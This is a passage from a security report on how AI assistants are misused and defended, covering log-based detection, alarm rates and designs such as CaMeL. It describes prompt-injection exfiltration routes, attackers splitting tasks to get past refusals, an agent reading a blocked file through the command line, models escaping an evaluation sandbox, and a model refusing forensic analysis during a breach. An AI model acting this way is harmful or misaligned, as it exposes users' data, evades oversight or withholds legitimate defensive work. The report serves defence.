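A useful classification has to record first whose assistant the attacker used. It also has to distinguish attacks delivered through content from attacks that start from a foothold, which T0053 groups together. It must separate use of the assistant's built-in capabilities from use of code the attacker introduced, which T0086 can group together. OWASP has a separate entry for code execution but no entry that naturally fits an intruder who signs in and gives the assistant instructions.

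MITRE's remark about tools that users can't reach directly suggests a fourth question: did the assistant give the attacker access they would otherwise have lacked, or only save them work? The answers for five attacks are quite different:

| Attack | Whose assistant | How the attacker controlled it | What did the harm | Did it add access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in a stolen account | The victim's | By signing in as the employee | Built-in search and writing | Usually not |
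| EchoLeak | The victim's | Through an email | Built-in search and web links | Yes |
| Nx | The victim's | Through malware on the machine | Mostly the malware, helped by the agent's file search | No |
| Friendly Fire | The victim's | Through a library's documentation | A foreign program | Yes |
| 2025 espionage campaign | The attacker's | As its ordinary user | Attack tools and stolen credentials | Not through a victim's assistant |

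What a company needs to fix depends on whether the assistant gave the attacker new access. Restricting the assistant removes any access it added, but if it only saved the attacker work, the company also has to remove the attacker's foothold.

These distinctions also affect statistics. Counting the espionage campaign as living off the agent would add about 30 targeted organisations to the total, although none is known to have had its own assistant used against it.

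## Why misuse of an assistant is hard to detect

An investigator who suspects somebody has misused an assistant may have up to five kinds of records. Different people hold them, and each kind has gaps.

| Record | What misuse can leave in it | Who usually holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The request itself, such as a search for every password | The provider; the employer, if it collects them; the user, as chat history | Who was at the keyboard |
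| Tool calls | Files read, commands run and messages sent, in order | The employer, if it collects them; sometimes the user's own machine | Often the request behind them |
| Identity | Actions in mail, file and customer systems under an account's name | The employer and the providers of those systems | Often whether the person or an agent acted |
| Processes | Programs that the agent started and files they touched | The employer, through security software on the machine | The conversation |
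| Network traffic | Connections to the model's provider and to unusual sites | The employer, while the machine uses its network | Usually the content and the program responsible |

An office assistant that runs on its provider's servers leaves few traces in the last two, because most of its work happens on machines the employer doesn't control. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can leave traces in all five.

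### What the records leave out

Prompts are usually the best evidence of what somebody wanted, but they are the most intrusive to collect. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company logged the actions of the coding agent Cursor on more than 1,100 company machines over two months. The log contains commands, file paths and tool names, but no prompts, answers or file contents. Elastic says leaving these out made the monitoring much easier to explain to its engineers. It also means that an agent following a hidden instruction would show up only through its actions.

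Employers can choose to collect more data. Elastic reports that Claude Code and Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general office work, can export the user's request, the result of each tool call, and whether the user or the software approved the call. In an attack like the one on Nx, the approval field would presumably show automatic approval, but it would show the same for any developer who works in auto-approval mode.

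The Cursor log starts as a file that the developer can edit, so malware running under the developer's account could presumably edit it too. Elastic therefore treats a machine that stays active but stops sending events as a warning sign. A provider's records are harder for an intruder to alter, but they can be incomplete, as Copilot's audit log was before August 2025.

Tool-call records show what the agent requested, which may be only part of what the machine then did. If an agent writes a program and runs it, Prempti, a monitoring tool for coding agents described by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), can monitor the request to run the program but not what the program does to the system. Security software on the machine can record those actions, but it normally has no access to the conversation.

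Network records are the least useful for detecting misuse. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how companies can find agents that employees installed without approval. It points out that the network shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it. The connection often goes to a content delivery network that also serves unrelated websites. On-device models produce no outside traffic.

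### One log entry, four explanations

Suppose a log records that an assistant opened a list of customer discounts under an account manager's name. At least four things could have happened:

| What happened | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The account manager asked for the list | The stored prompt |
| The agent opened it as a step in another task | The prompt, together with the order of the tool calls |
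| Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to open it | The email, and a prompt that asked for something else |
| An intruder in the account asked for it | Sign-in and device records, since the prompt may look normal |

The same account takes the same action in all four cases. Mike Nichols of Elastic told Help Net Security that an attacker's activity through an agent "looks exactly like the employee who installed it".

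When an agent uses a person's credential, no later log can show which of them acted, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes credentials that name both the person and the agent, so that the receiving system can log both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says the technology for this already exists in mature standards, but many companies have not applied it. In a survey cited by *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

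It can also be impossible to tell which task an action belonged to. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) give an example in which one agent works on two jobs at once and leaves six log entries across a file store, a chat service and a company wiki. The entries could be assigned to the jobs by call chain or by service, and both assignments fit the log equally well. So do all the others, 64 in total, because each entry could belong to either job. Mishra and Sharad prove that the same ambiguity exists in any log that doesn't record the job. Later analysis can't resolve it, so they propose attaching a job identifier to each action as it happens.

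Mishra and Sharad of Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, say this would not reveal intent. If a hidden instruction makes the agent open a file, the log will correctly attribute the action to the job the user gave the agent. Credentials that name both the employee and the agent have a similar limit, because the log will show the same two names when an intruder uses the employee's agent.

Detecting injected instructions requires comparing the assistant's action with the user's request. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does this by recording where the contents of each tool call came from and, in doubtful cases, having a model judge whether the action fits the user's prompt. The agent reports these sources itself, so the system does not rely on them completely. The comparison cannot detect misuse in a stolen session, because the intruder wrote the prompt and the action fits it.

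*TraceAegis* (2025) has the same gap, because it attributes an agent's abnormal behaviour either to a user who asks for something outside the agent's purpose or to a tool that returns bad or malicious output. An intruder's ordinary-looking request fits neither category.

### Two investigations

In July 2026, Elastic came across a case it could not resolve. Claude Code on a developer's Mac had started command-line sessions that logged in to a web address on a free tunnel service, which gives a program on a laptop a public address. The sessions downloaded spending figures through that address, opened a second tunnel, and installed a background job to restore the connection after a restart.

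These actions could be an intruder's attempt to keep access to a machine, or the result of a developer asking the agent to set up remote access to a private dashboard. Elastic found that several detection rules fired but none covered the whole sequence. It advises analysts to treat such alerts as serious, reconstruct the session, and record both explanations if the evidence supports both.

In the second case, in March 2026, a developer noticed that a Linux computer's fans were loud and asked Codex for help. The cause was a hidden program mining cryptocurrency, which Codex slowed down but didn't stop. The developer then installed security software from Huntress, which immediately raised a series of alerts. Huntress' *Codex Red* attributes some of them to Codex's attempts to fix the machine and others to at least two groups of attackers who were on it at the same time.

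Codex's commands looked much like an attacker's reconnaissance. To tell the two apart, the analysts had to match the Codex session logs and chat history to the times of the alerts. The attackers had not misused Codex, and its owner was available to help. If an intruder had been typing the requests, the chat history would have contained both people's prompts, and the analysts would have had to work out who wrote each one.

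### What a small error rate does to a large log

Hostile actions are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if a company's agents perform one million actions a day, ten of them hostile, a detector that catches 99% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about ten correct alerts and 1,000 false ones each day.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about ten a day.
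- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000 a day.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9, or about 1%.

Checking these alarms at five minutes each would take about 84 hours of work a day. Catching every hostile action would barely change the result. Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would help more, but even then only 9% of alarms would be real.

Linking events can do better. Suppose the million actions fall into 20,000 sessions of 50, with the hostile ones in two sessions of five each, and that the detector's mistakes are independent of one another. Grouping the alarms by session doesn't help much by itself, because the false ones would still affect about 975 sessions. The improvement comes from requiring several flagged actions in the same session:

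| What raises an alarm | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged action | About 1,000 | About 10 | 1% |
| A session with at least two flagged actions | About 24 | 2 | 8% |
| A session with at least three flagged actions | About 0.4 | 2 | 84% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because false alarms tend to cluster in practice. A developer doing something unusual but legitimate may set off the same rule repeatedly. If the 1,000 false alarms came from 100 such sessions with ten each, both session rules would flag all 100, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. The tunnel case on the Mac was a session like this, with many alerts but no clear answer.

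An attacker can also stay below the threshold. If the ten hostile actions were in ten different sessions, a rule that required three flagged actions in one session would miss nearly all of them. An intruder who asks an office assistant one well-chosen question may need only a few actions, and each may look ordinary.

Some evidence from real attackers suggests that sequences of actions are more informative than single actions. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* reports that the least capable attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most capable about 20. The article, written by an employee of the data company Cribl, concludes that defenders learn more from how techniques follow one another than from how many there are.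 However, these attackers were using their own accounts, so Anthropic could look at everything an account did without having to separate it from an innocent user's work.

CrowdStrike's figures show how much filtering security companies already do. Its threat hunters narrow more than seven trillion events a day to about 14 million leads, according to SecurityBrief US. These result in some 36,000 customer alerts a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. That is about 100 alerts a day, or one for every 140,000 leads.

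AI agents are adding to the leads that security teams must investigate, though it is unclear by how much. One CrowdStrike summary says that agents trigger 2.5 times more leads than manual activity, while another says that leads from agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of those from people. Either way, the company finds it harder to distinguish attacks from expected AI activity.

### What carries over from older detection

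Command classifiers still apply when an agent runs commands, since those commands can reach the same logs as a person's. The 2021 classifier by Ongun and colleagues examined each command together with the one that started it. They left out longer sequences to save resources, reasoning that a program's name and options usually reveal malicious use. This reasoning is less convincing for a coding agent, whose normal work includes exploring a system and installing software. Their results also date from before such agents were common.

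**Behavioural baselines**, which describe what is normal for a user or machine, carry over better. In Elastic's example, agents on a machine normally read about four credential files a day, so twenty such reads in an hour, outside the project the developer is working on, would be worth investigating. This kind of check might well have caught the broad search in the Nx attack, but it would do little against an intruder who makes the same requests the employee makes every day.

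Unusual activity is common among legitimate users. Elastic's staff used more than 300 MCP servers, and 86% of them had only one or two users. An alarm for every rarely used server would therefore cover most of them. Agents also make baselines less stable, because they may use different tools each time they carry out the same request.

**Process ancestry**, the record of which program started which, can show that a command came from an agent. The signs of misuse proposed for Chrome's built-in model partly depend on it. But the record may not connect a command to the agent if the agent sets it up to run later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has an agent schedule an hourly task. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler, not the agent, starts the task, which connects to the attacker's machine. The agent may no longer be running by then.

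The agent's log contains the request but not the later connection, which appears in the system's log. From that log, investigators can at best trace the connection to the agent, not to the request. AgentLoupe reads the prompt before encryption and labels it in the core of the operating system. The label follows any file the agent writes and any program that later opens or runs that file. In two staged attacks, AgentLoupe linked the delayed action to the original conversation, and it slowed the agent by at most 8%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels miss a link or mark something unrelated.

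### What doesn't carry over

Commands have a fixed vocabulary, so a rule can look for a particular program used with a particular option. Requests to an assistant are harder to match with a rule because they can be worded in countless ways, in any language, and an attacker can split one into several harmless-looking questions. The Nx attackers used four versions of their request in one night, all to get a list of files.

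Oesch and colleagues suggest filtering the prompts sent to local models and setting alerts for reconnaissance questions or use at unusual hours. They also want defenders to share rules for recognising abuse, as defenders already do for network attacks, but they tested none of these measures. Shared rules seem likely to work better against malware that sends the same prompt on every victim's machine than against a person who makes up each question.

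Security companies therefore look at context as well as wording. *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (Loregian, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Darktrace sent a customer an email with hidden instructions in white text. Darktrace's product rated the email 93 out of 100 for abnormality and moved it to junk. The product recognised text that seemed to be written for a machine, but it also considered that the sender was unknown and used a free email service. Those signs about the sender would have been missing if the attack had come from a business partner's stolen account. The result is for one email in a vendor's test of its own product, and no error rate is given.

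### Measured error rates

Published error rates for detecting misused agents are scarce, and the available ones come from staged or simulated activity.

Canale and Soulis ran the most transparent test, but it measured detection of an agent's presence rather than its misuse. They compared 12 artificial agents with nine harmless workloads on one Windows computer. Three of the nine were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to a non-AI service. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. About 70% of the rules' alarms were correct.

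The researchers' own detector also checks which service a program contacts. It flagged none of the nine and found every agent in most runs, but the researchers had changed it after an earlier version wrongly flagged one of the nine. This check works because, unlike its twin, an agent contacts a model provider. It can't reveal misuse of an approved agent, which contacts the same provider no matter who gives the instructions.

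*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) comes closer to measuring misuse. Its system, NeuroTaint, searches an agent's records afterwards for cases where content from an untrusted source influenced a later action, including through memory. In a test of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of these cases, and 92.1% of its findings were correct. If half the scenarios contained such a case, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged about 8% of the rest. At that rate, it would raise about 1,600 false alarms a day in the illustrative company with 20,000 sessions. Many correct findings would also be harmless, since an assistant that answers an email is supposed to act on what the email says.

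*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a form of linking, a rule that lets suspicion accumulate over a run, in two simulated systems. The rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm on one set of runs, but two correct detections and five false alarms on another, so its value depended heavily on the tasks.

The same study found a weakness in using a language model as the auditor. Of 59 detections by one version of the system, 14 happened only because the model's provider refused to process the record, which the system counted as a sign of danger. Refusals were a fairly good signal, occurring in 14 unsafe runs and one safe one, but an analyst can't tell from a refusal what went wrong.

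None of these tests used records from a working company, whereas Ongun and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on data from real customers' computers. Elastic's Cursor log, which contains over 13 million events, would suit a similar test for agents, but Elastic gives no error rate for its searches of the log.

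## Limiting what a misused assistant can do

To do harm through an assistant, an attacker has to control it, use it to reach something valuable, and make it act. Stealing data usually also requires a way to send the data out, and keeping access requires something that persists after the session ends. A defence can target any of these five requirements.

Some defences separate the user's instructions from text that strangers wrote. These can stop remote injection, but not an intruder in a stolen session, because the system treats the intruder's requests as the user's. Limits on what data the assistant can access, what actions it can take and where it can send data apply no matter who makes the request, so they can help against both kinds of attacker, provided the intruder can't switch them off.

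| What the attacker loses | Defence | Remote injection (broad sense) | Intruder with a foothold (strict sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Separating instructions from content | Strong | None, since the intruder's requests count as trusted |
| Control | Model refusals | Partial | Weak, since the intruder can rephrase |
| Reach | Least privilege for data | Strong | Partial, since the stolen account keeps its own access |
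| Power to act | Fixed limits on tools | Strong | Strong for actions only the assistant can take |
| Power to act | Approval by the user | Partial, since users stop reading | None, unless somebody else approves |
| Power to act | Sandbox | Strong for commands | Partial, since malware can run outside it |
| A way out | Restricted destinations | Strong against theft | Partial, since the intruder can read the answers |
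| Persistence | Reviewed memory, short-lived credentials | Partial | Partial, once the foothold is gone |

### Separating instructions from content

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps a stranger's text from choosing what an assistant does. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

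1. A "privileged" model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the address, a "quarantined" model reads the email and returns one. This model can't call tools.
3. The software labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from an email.
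4. Before sending, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. If the recipient is trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the software can ask the user.

Hidden instructions in the email can't add a step to the program, because it is written before the quarantined model reads them. They could still make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To catch this, CaMeL adds the labels and rules to a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023.

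Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with injected attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in the original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests support the security result but show a much larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Garby, Gordon and Sands reran the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). CaMeL blocked every attack with its rules switched on, but completed 37.5% of the ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the rules off.

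Both papers promote a competing design, so their results call for some caution. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes one of CaMeL's designers, also reports a substantial loss. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, even with no rules configured. This is partly because the privileged model has to plan for data it has never seen. Once configured, the rules also forbid some of what users legitimately want, such as paying the amount stated in a file.

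Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. In their example, one agent fetches job applicants' details from a database and another emails a summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database can't change the first agent's plan, but it can reach the second agent through the summary, which becomes part of that agent's request. The second agent treats the instruction as its user's words and emails the data to the attacker. The researchers' successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, passes outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

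Those averages depend mostly on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had little to prevent in the newest models on this fixed set of attacks, though attackers who adapt to their target might succeed more often.

Another successor, by Garby and colleagues, has a computer-checked proof that its labels follow data correctly, which CaMeL lacks. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without rules, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Separation can't easily prevent this, because the user has told the agent to follow the instructions in the file. Requests like "deal with this morning's mail" have the same problem.

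Agents that work by looking at a screen are harder to protect because they normally choose each click after seeing the last result. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan with branches for everything it might encounter. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, but could steer the agent into a branch it already contained, for instance with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

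None of these designs stops an intruder in the user's session. The privileged model would write a program for the intruder's request just as it would for the employee's. But a rule that blocks unknown recipients outright would still apply to the intruder.

### What refusals are worth

Refusals by the model could in principle work against both attackers, because they depend on what the request is for. In the Nx attack, refusals stopped some of the searches.

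The best field evidence comes from Cisco Talos, which collected prompt records from machines where attackers had used coding assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* dates the research to 4 August 2026. The attackers used their own assistants, but a victim's assistant may run on the same models.

Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Models refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but in other conversations they accepted unverified claims of permission for similar work. One model resisted an operator's requests only after it had built the basic attack tool. When a model refused another attacker's requests, the attacker switched to one without restrictions.

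Splitting an attack into small tasks was also effective. A model assesses the request it receives, and a small piece of an attack may look like routine administration. In one automated toolkit, more than a dozen agents each had a narrow task, and none had the whole objective. Talos found little to no evidence that the models objected.

Talos gives no refusal rate, and attackers who gave up after a refusal may have left fewer records to find, so the findings can't show what share of attacks refusals prevent. They do show that a determined person can often get past a refusal, as the ransomware operator in the Gambit Security case did by opening a new session.

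An office assistant has even less evidence for detecting misuse, because an intruder's request can be worded exactly like an employee's. Making models refuse more would also hurt defenders. A model delayed the response to a July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face by refusing to analyse forensic data, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*.

### Reach into data

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. An employer can apply it to whole tools, to the actions within a tool, and to the values (parameters) the assistant may fill in. For example, a support assistant might have access to the ticket system but not email, be able to search tickets but not close them, and search only the tickets of the customer it is helping.

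The medical supplier's assistant was able to leak hospitals' discounts because the system did not restrict its search parameters. The assistant needed to read customer records, so removing the tool would have made it useless. If the system had limited each search to the hospital whose email the assistant was answering, the other hospitals' discounts would never have entered its context. With that limit, the account manager would have to compare customers' prices without the assistant or start a separate task with wider access.

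The software that receives an assistant's requests has to enforce the limits on them, because an instruction to the model is only more text that an attacker can try to override. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing controls close to the effect they limit, so that a payment system, for example, enforces its own maximum payment. It also warns that a connection can gain new powers. An update may let a read-only tool write data, so new actions should stay off until somebody has reviewed them.

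Fixed limits on parameters can't prevent every unauthorized action. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices detects that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. OpenAI proposes tying permission to the task as well as to the tool.

**Short-lived credentials** are one way to limit what a misused assistant can do. When an employee starts a task, the system issues a token that records who asked, which agent is acting and what the task is. The agent's software exchanges it for narrower tokens, each valid for a short time and for one system. A token for reading tickets then can't send an email, and a stolen copy soon expires. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked a day later, whereas tokens valid for an hour would have expired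 long before then. However, long jobs may stop halfway and need fresh permission.

Access that expires quickly does less against an intruder in a live session, who can start another task. Limiting what the assistant can reach at least forces that intruder to search by hand.

### Power to act

Employers can make an assistant ask for approval before it does something consequential, such as paying a bill or deleting records. This works only if people read the request. Constant requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users click "yes" out of habit.

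Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

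Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own code. The gap is far too large for these factors to explain fully. In normal use, developers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Many of those rejections are probably disagreements about design, but they suggest that people pay attention to infrequent, substantial decisions, so an assistant should rarely ask for approval.

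The classifier also let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study and, after improvements, 7% of a set of artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran with no approvals, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. Willison doubts that any classifier could catch instructions to install an ordinary-looking package that turns out to steal data. Friendly Fire had just used a similar trick on agents in auto-approval mode.

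Requiring approval stops an intruder only if someone other than the intruder has to give it. A company could require a second employee to confirm a change of bank details, or send the approval request to a separate device that the intruder doesn't have. Either check would be too slow for every email but reasonable for large payments.

A **sandbox** limits an agent's access to files, network connections and other programs. The operating system or a separate virtual machine enforces these limits, so they apply no matter who approved a command. The sandbox has to cover every program the agent can start, because an agent can get around a limit that exists only inside one tool. For example, Google's coding tool Antigravity wouldn't open certain private files by default. In a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, Gemini was blocked from opening one of these files and read it through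 the command line instead.

Sandboxes can fail too. Talos describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI and Hugging Face in which models being evaluated with deliberately relaxed safeguards escaped a sandbox and broke into production systems. A strict sandbox also keeps a coding agent from testing its work against real services. Willison suggests giving agents credentials only for test accounts with spending limits, which reduces the damage if the credentials leak. Malware already running on the developer's machine can read files outside the sandbox without the agent's help, so the sandbox limits only what the malware can do through the agent.

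### A way out for data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an assistant with private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is unsafe however good its filters are. Sellers may advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He recommends removing one of the three instead, usually the ability to send data out, because an assistant loses much more of its usefulness if it can't read private or outside material. Vendors have mostly done the same when researchers reported such attacks.

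ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released to personal accounts in June 2026, applies this idea to a whole product. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so the assistant sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, users also lose agent mode, the "deep research" feature, file downloads for analysis and images from the web, and search results may be out of date. Hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT and make an answer wrong.

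On a personal account, the user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and so could an intruder. In a managed workspace, administrators assign the mode to members by role, which protects better against a stolen session.

Less drastic products limit which addresses an assistant can contact. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes several such limits with holes:

- Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire. Researchers registered it in 2025 and received customer data there.
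- Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026 PromptArmor got it to upload a user's files there, into an account that an attacker would control.
- Claude's chat assistant could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out its user's name by following them. Anthropic has since removed the permission to follow links from opened pages.

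Salesforce had approved its old domain by name, and Anthropic its own servers, but both should have considered who could read the data sent there. The Atlassian ticket attack exploited the same flaw by sending data to a trusted system where an outsider could read it. OpenAI advises administrators to let an app write something only if they are confident that no attacker can see the result.

Restricting where data can be sent does little to stop an intruder who reads the assistant's answers on the victim's screen. It helps more when malware or a script controls the assistant, because the data still has to leave the machine.

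### Persistence

To end an attack, responders need to both stop the agent and revoke its authority, which OpenAI points out are separate operations. A stopped task may already have passed a valid token to another service, and revoking a token doesn't halt work in progress.

The assistant's memory also needs to be checked. Some of the attackers Talos studied had written standing permission into memory or configuration files, so that every later session began with it. They did this to their own assistants, but an intruder with a few minutes in a victim's account could try the same, and changing the password wouldn't delete the entry. OpenAI recommends isolating and reviewing what an agent remembers. Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, so users have to manage it separately. Switching memory off is the simplest protection, but users then have to tell the assistant their preferences again each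 time.

### Redesigning a mail assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a rule for designers. In a single session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it. The rule is broader than the lethal trifecta because it also covers damage such as deleting files.

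Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical mail assistant. Designers could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each version stops an attack in which an email tells the assistant to forward the inbox. But the version that reads only trusted senders' mail can still search and send for anyone signed in to the account, so it satisfies the rule while letting an intruder in the account use almost all of the assistant's abilities. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

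Suppose a company has a mail assistant that can search an employee's whole mailbox, send messages and open any web page. A stranger's email could tell it to find a password-reset message and send the link out, either by email or inside a web address. An intruder in the employee's session could ask for the same message directly. The company could add these restrictions:

| Restriction | What it prevents | Which task it breaks |
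|---|---|---|
| Search covers the last 90 days and leaves out password resets and sign-in codes | Either attacker getting those messages through the assistant | "What did we agree with this supplier last year?" |
| The assistant sends only to colleagues and existing contacts; a second person approves anyone else | Either attacker using it to mail data to a new address | Answering a new customer straight away |
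| The assistant reads stored copies of web pages only | Data leaving inside a web address | Checking a delivery or today's price |
| A separate session with no tools summarises mail from unknown senders, and its output can't reach the main assistant | A stranger's text starting a search or sending a message | Answering an enquiry with details from earlier mail |
| Each task gets its own token, which expires after an hour | A request for a summary turning into permission to send | Sorting a large mailbox overnight |

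The separate session gives the best protection against the stranger, because the hidden instructions never reach a model that can search or send. It doesn't stop the intruder, who uses the main assistant. If a stranger's text reaches the main assistant anyway, perhaps from a business partner's stolen account, the search limit keeps it from finding the reset link. The sending rule wouldn't stop the assistant from sending other data back to the partner's account, since the partner is an existing contact.

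Small exceptions that seem safe can undo a restriction. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026, Willison described an attack in which such a message contained an image from an outside server. When the user opened the message, loading the image could send the attacker a link to the user's files.

With all five restrictions in place, a stranger's email can still make the assistant summarize it falsely, and the employee has to open the original to notice. Until someone ends the stolen session, the intruder can still question the assistant about three months of mail, copy the answers, and find the password-reset message by searching the mailbox by hand.
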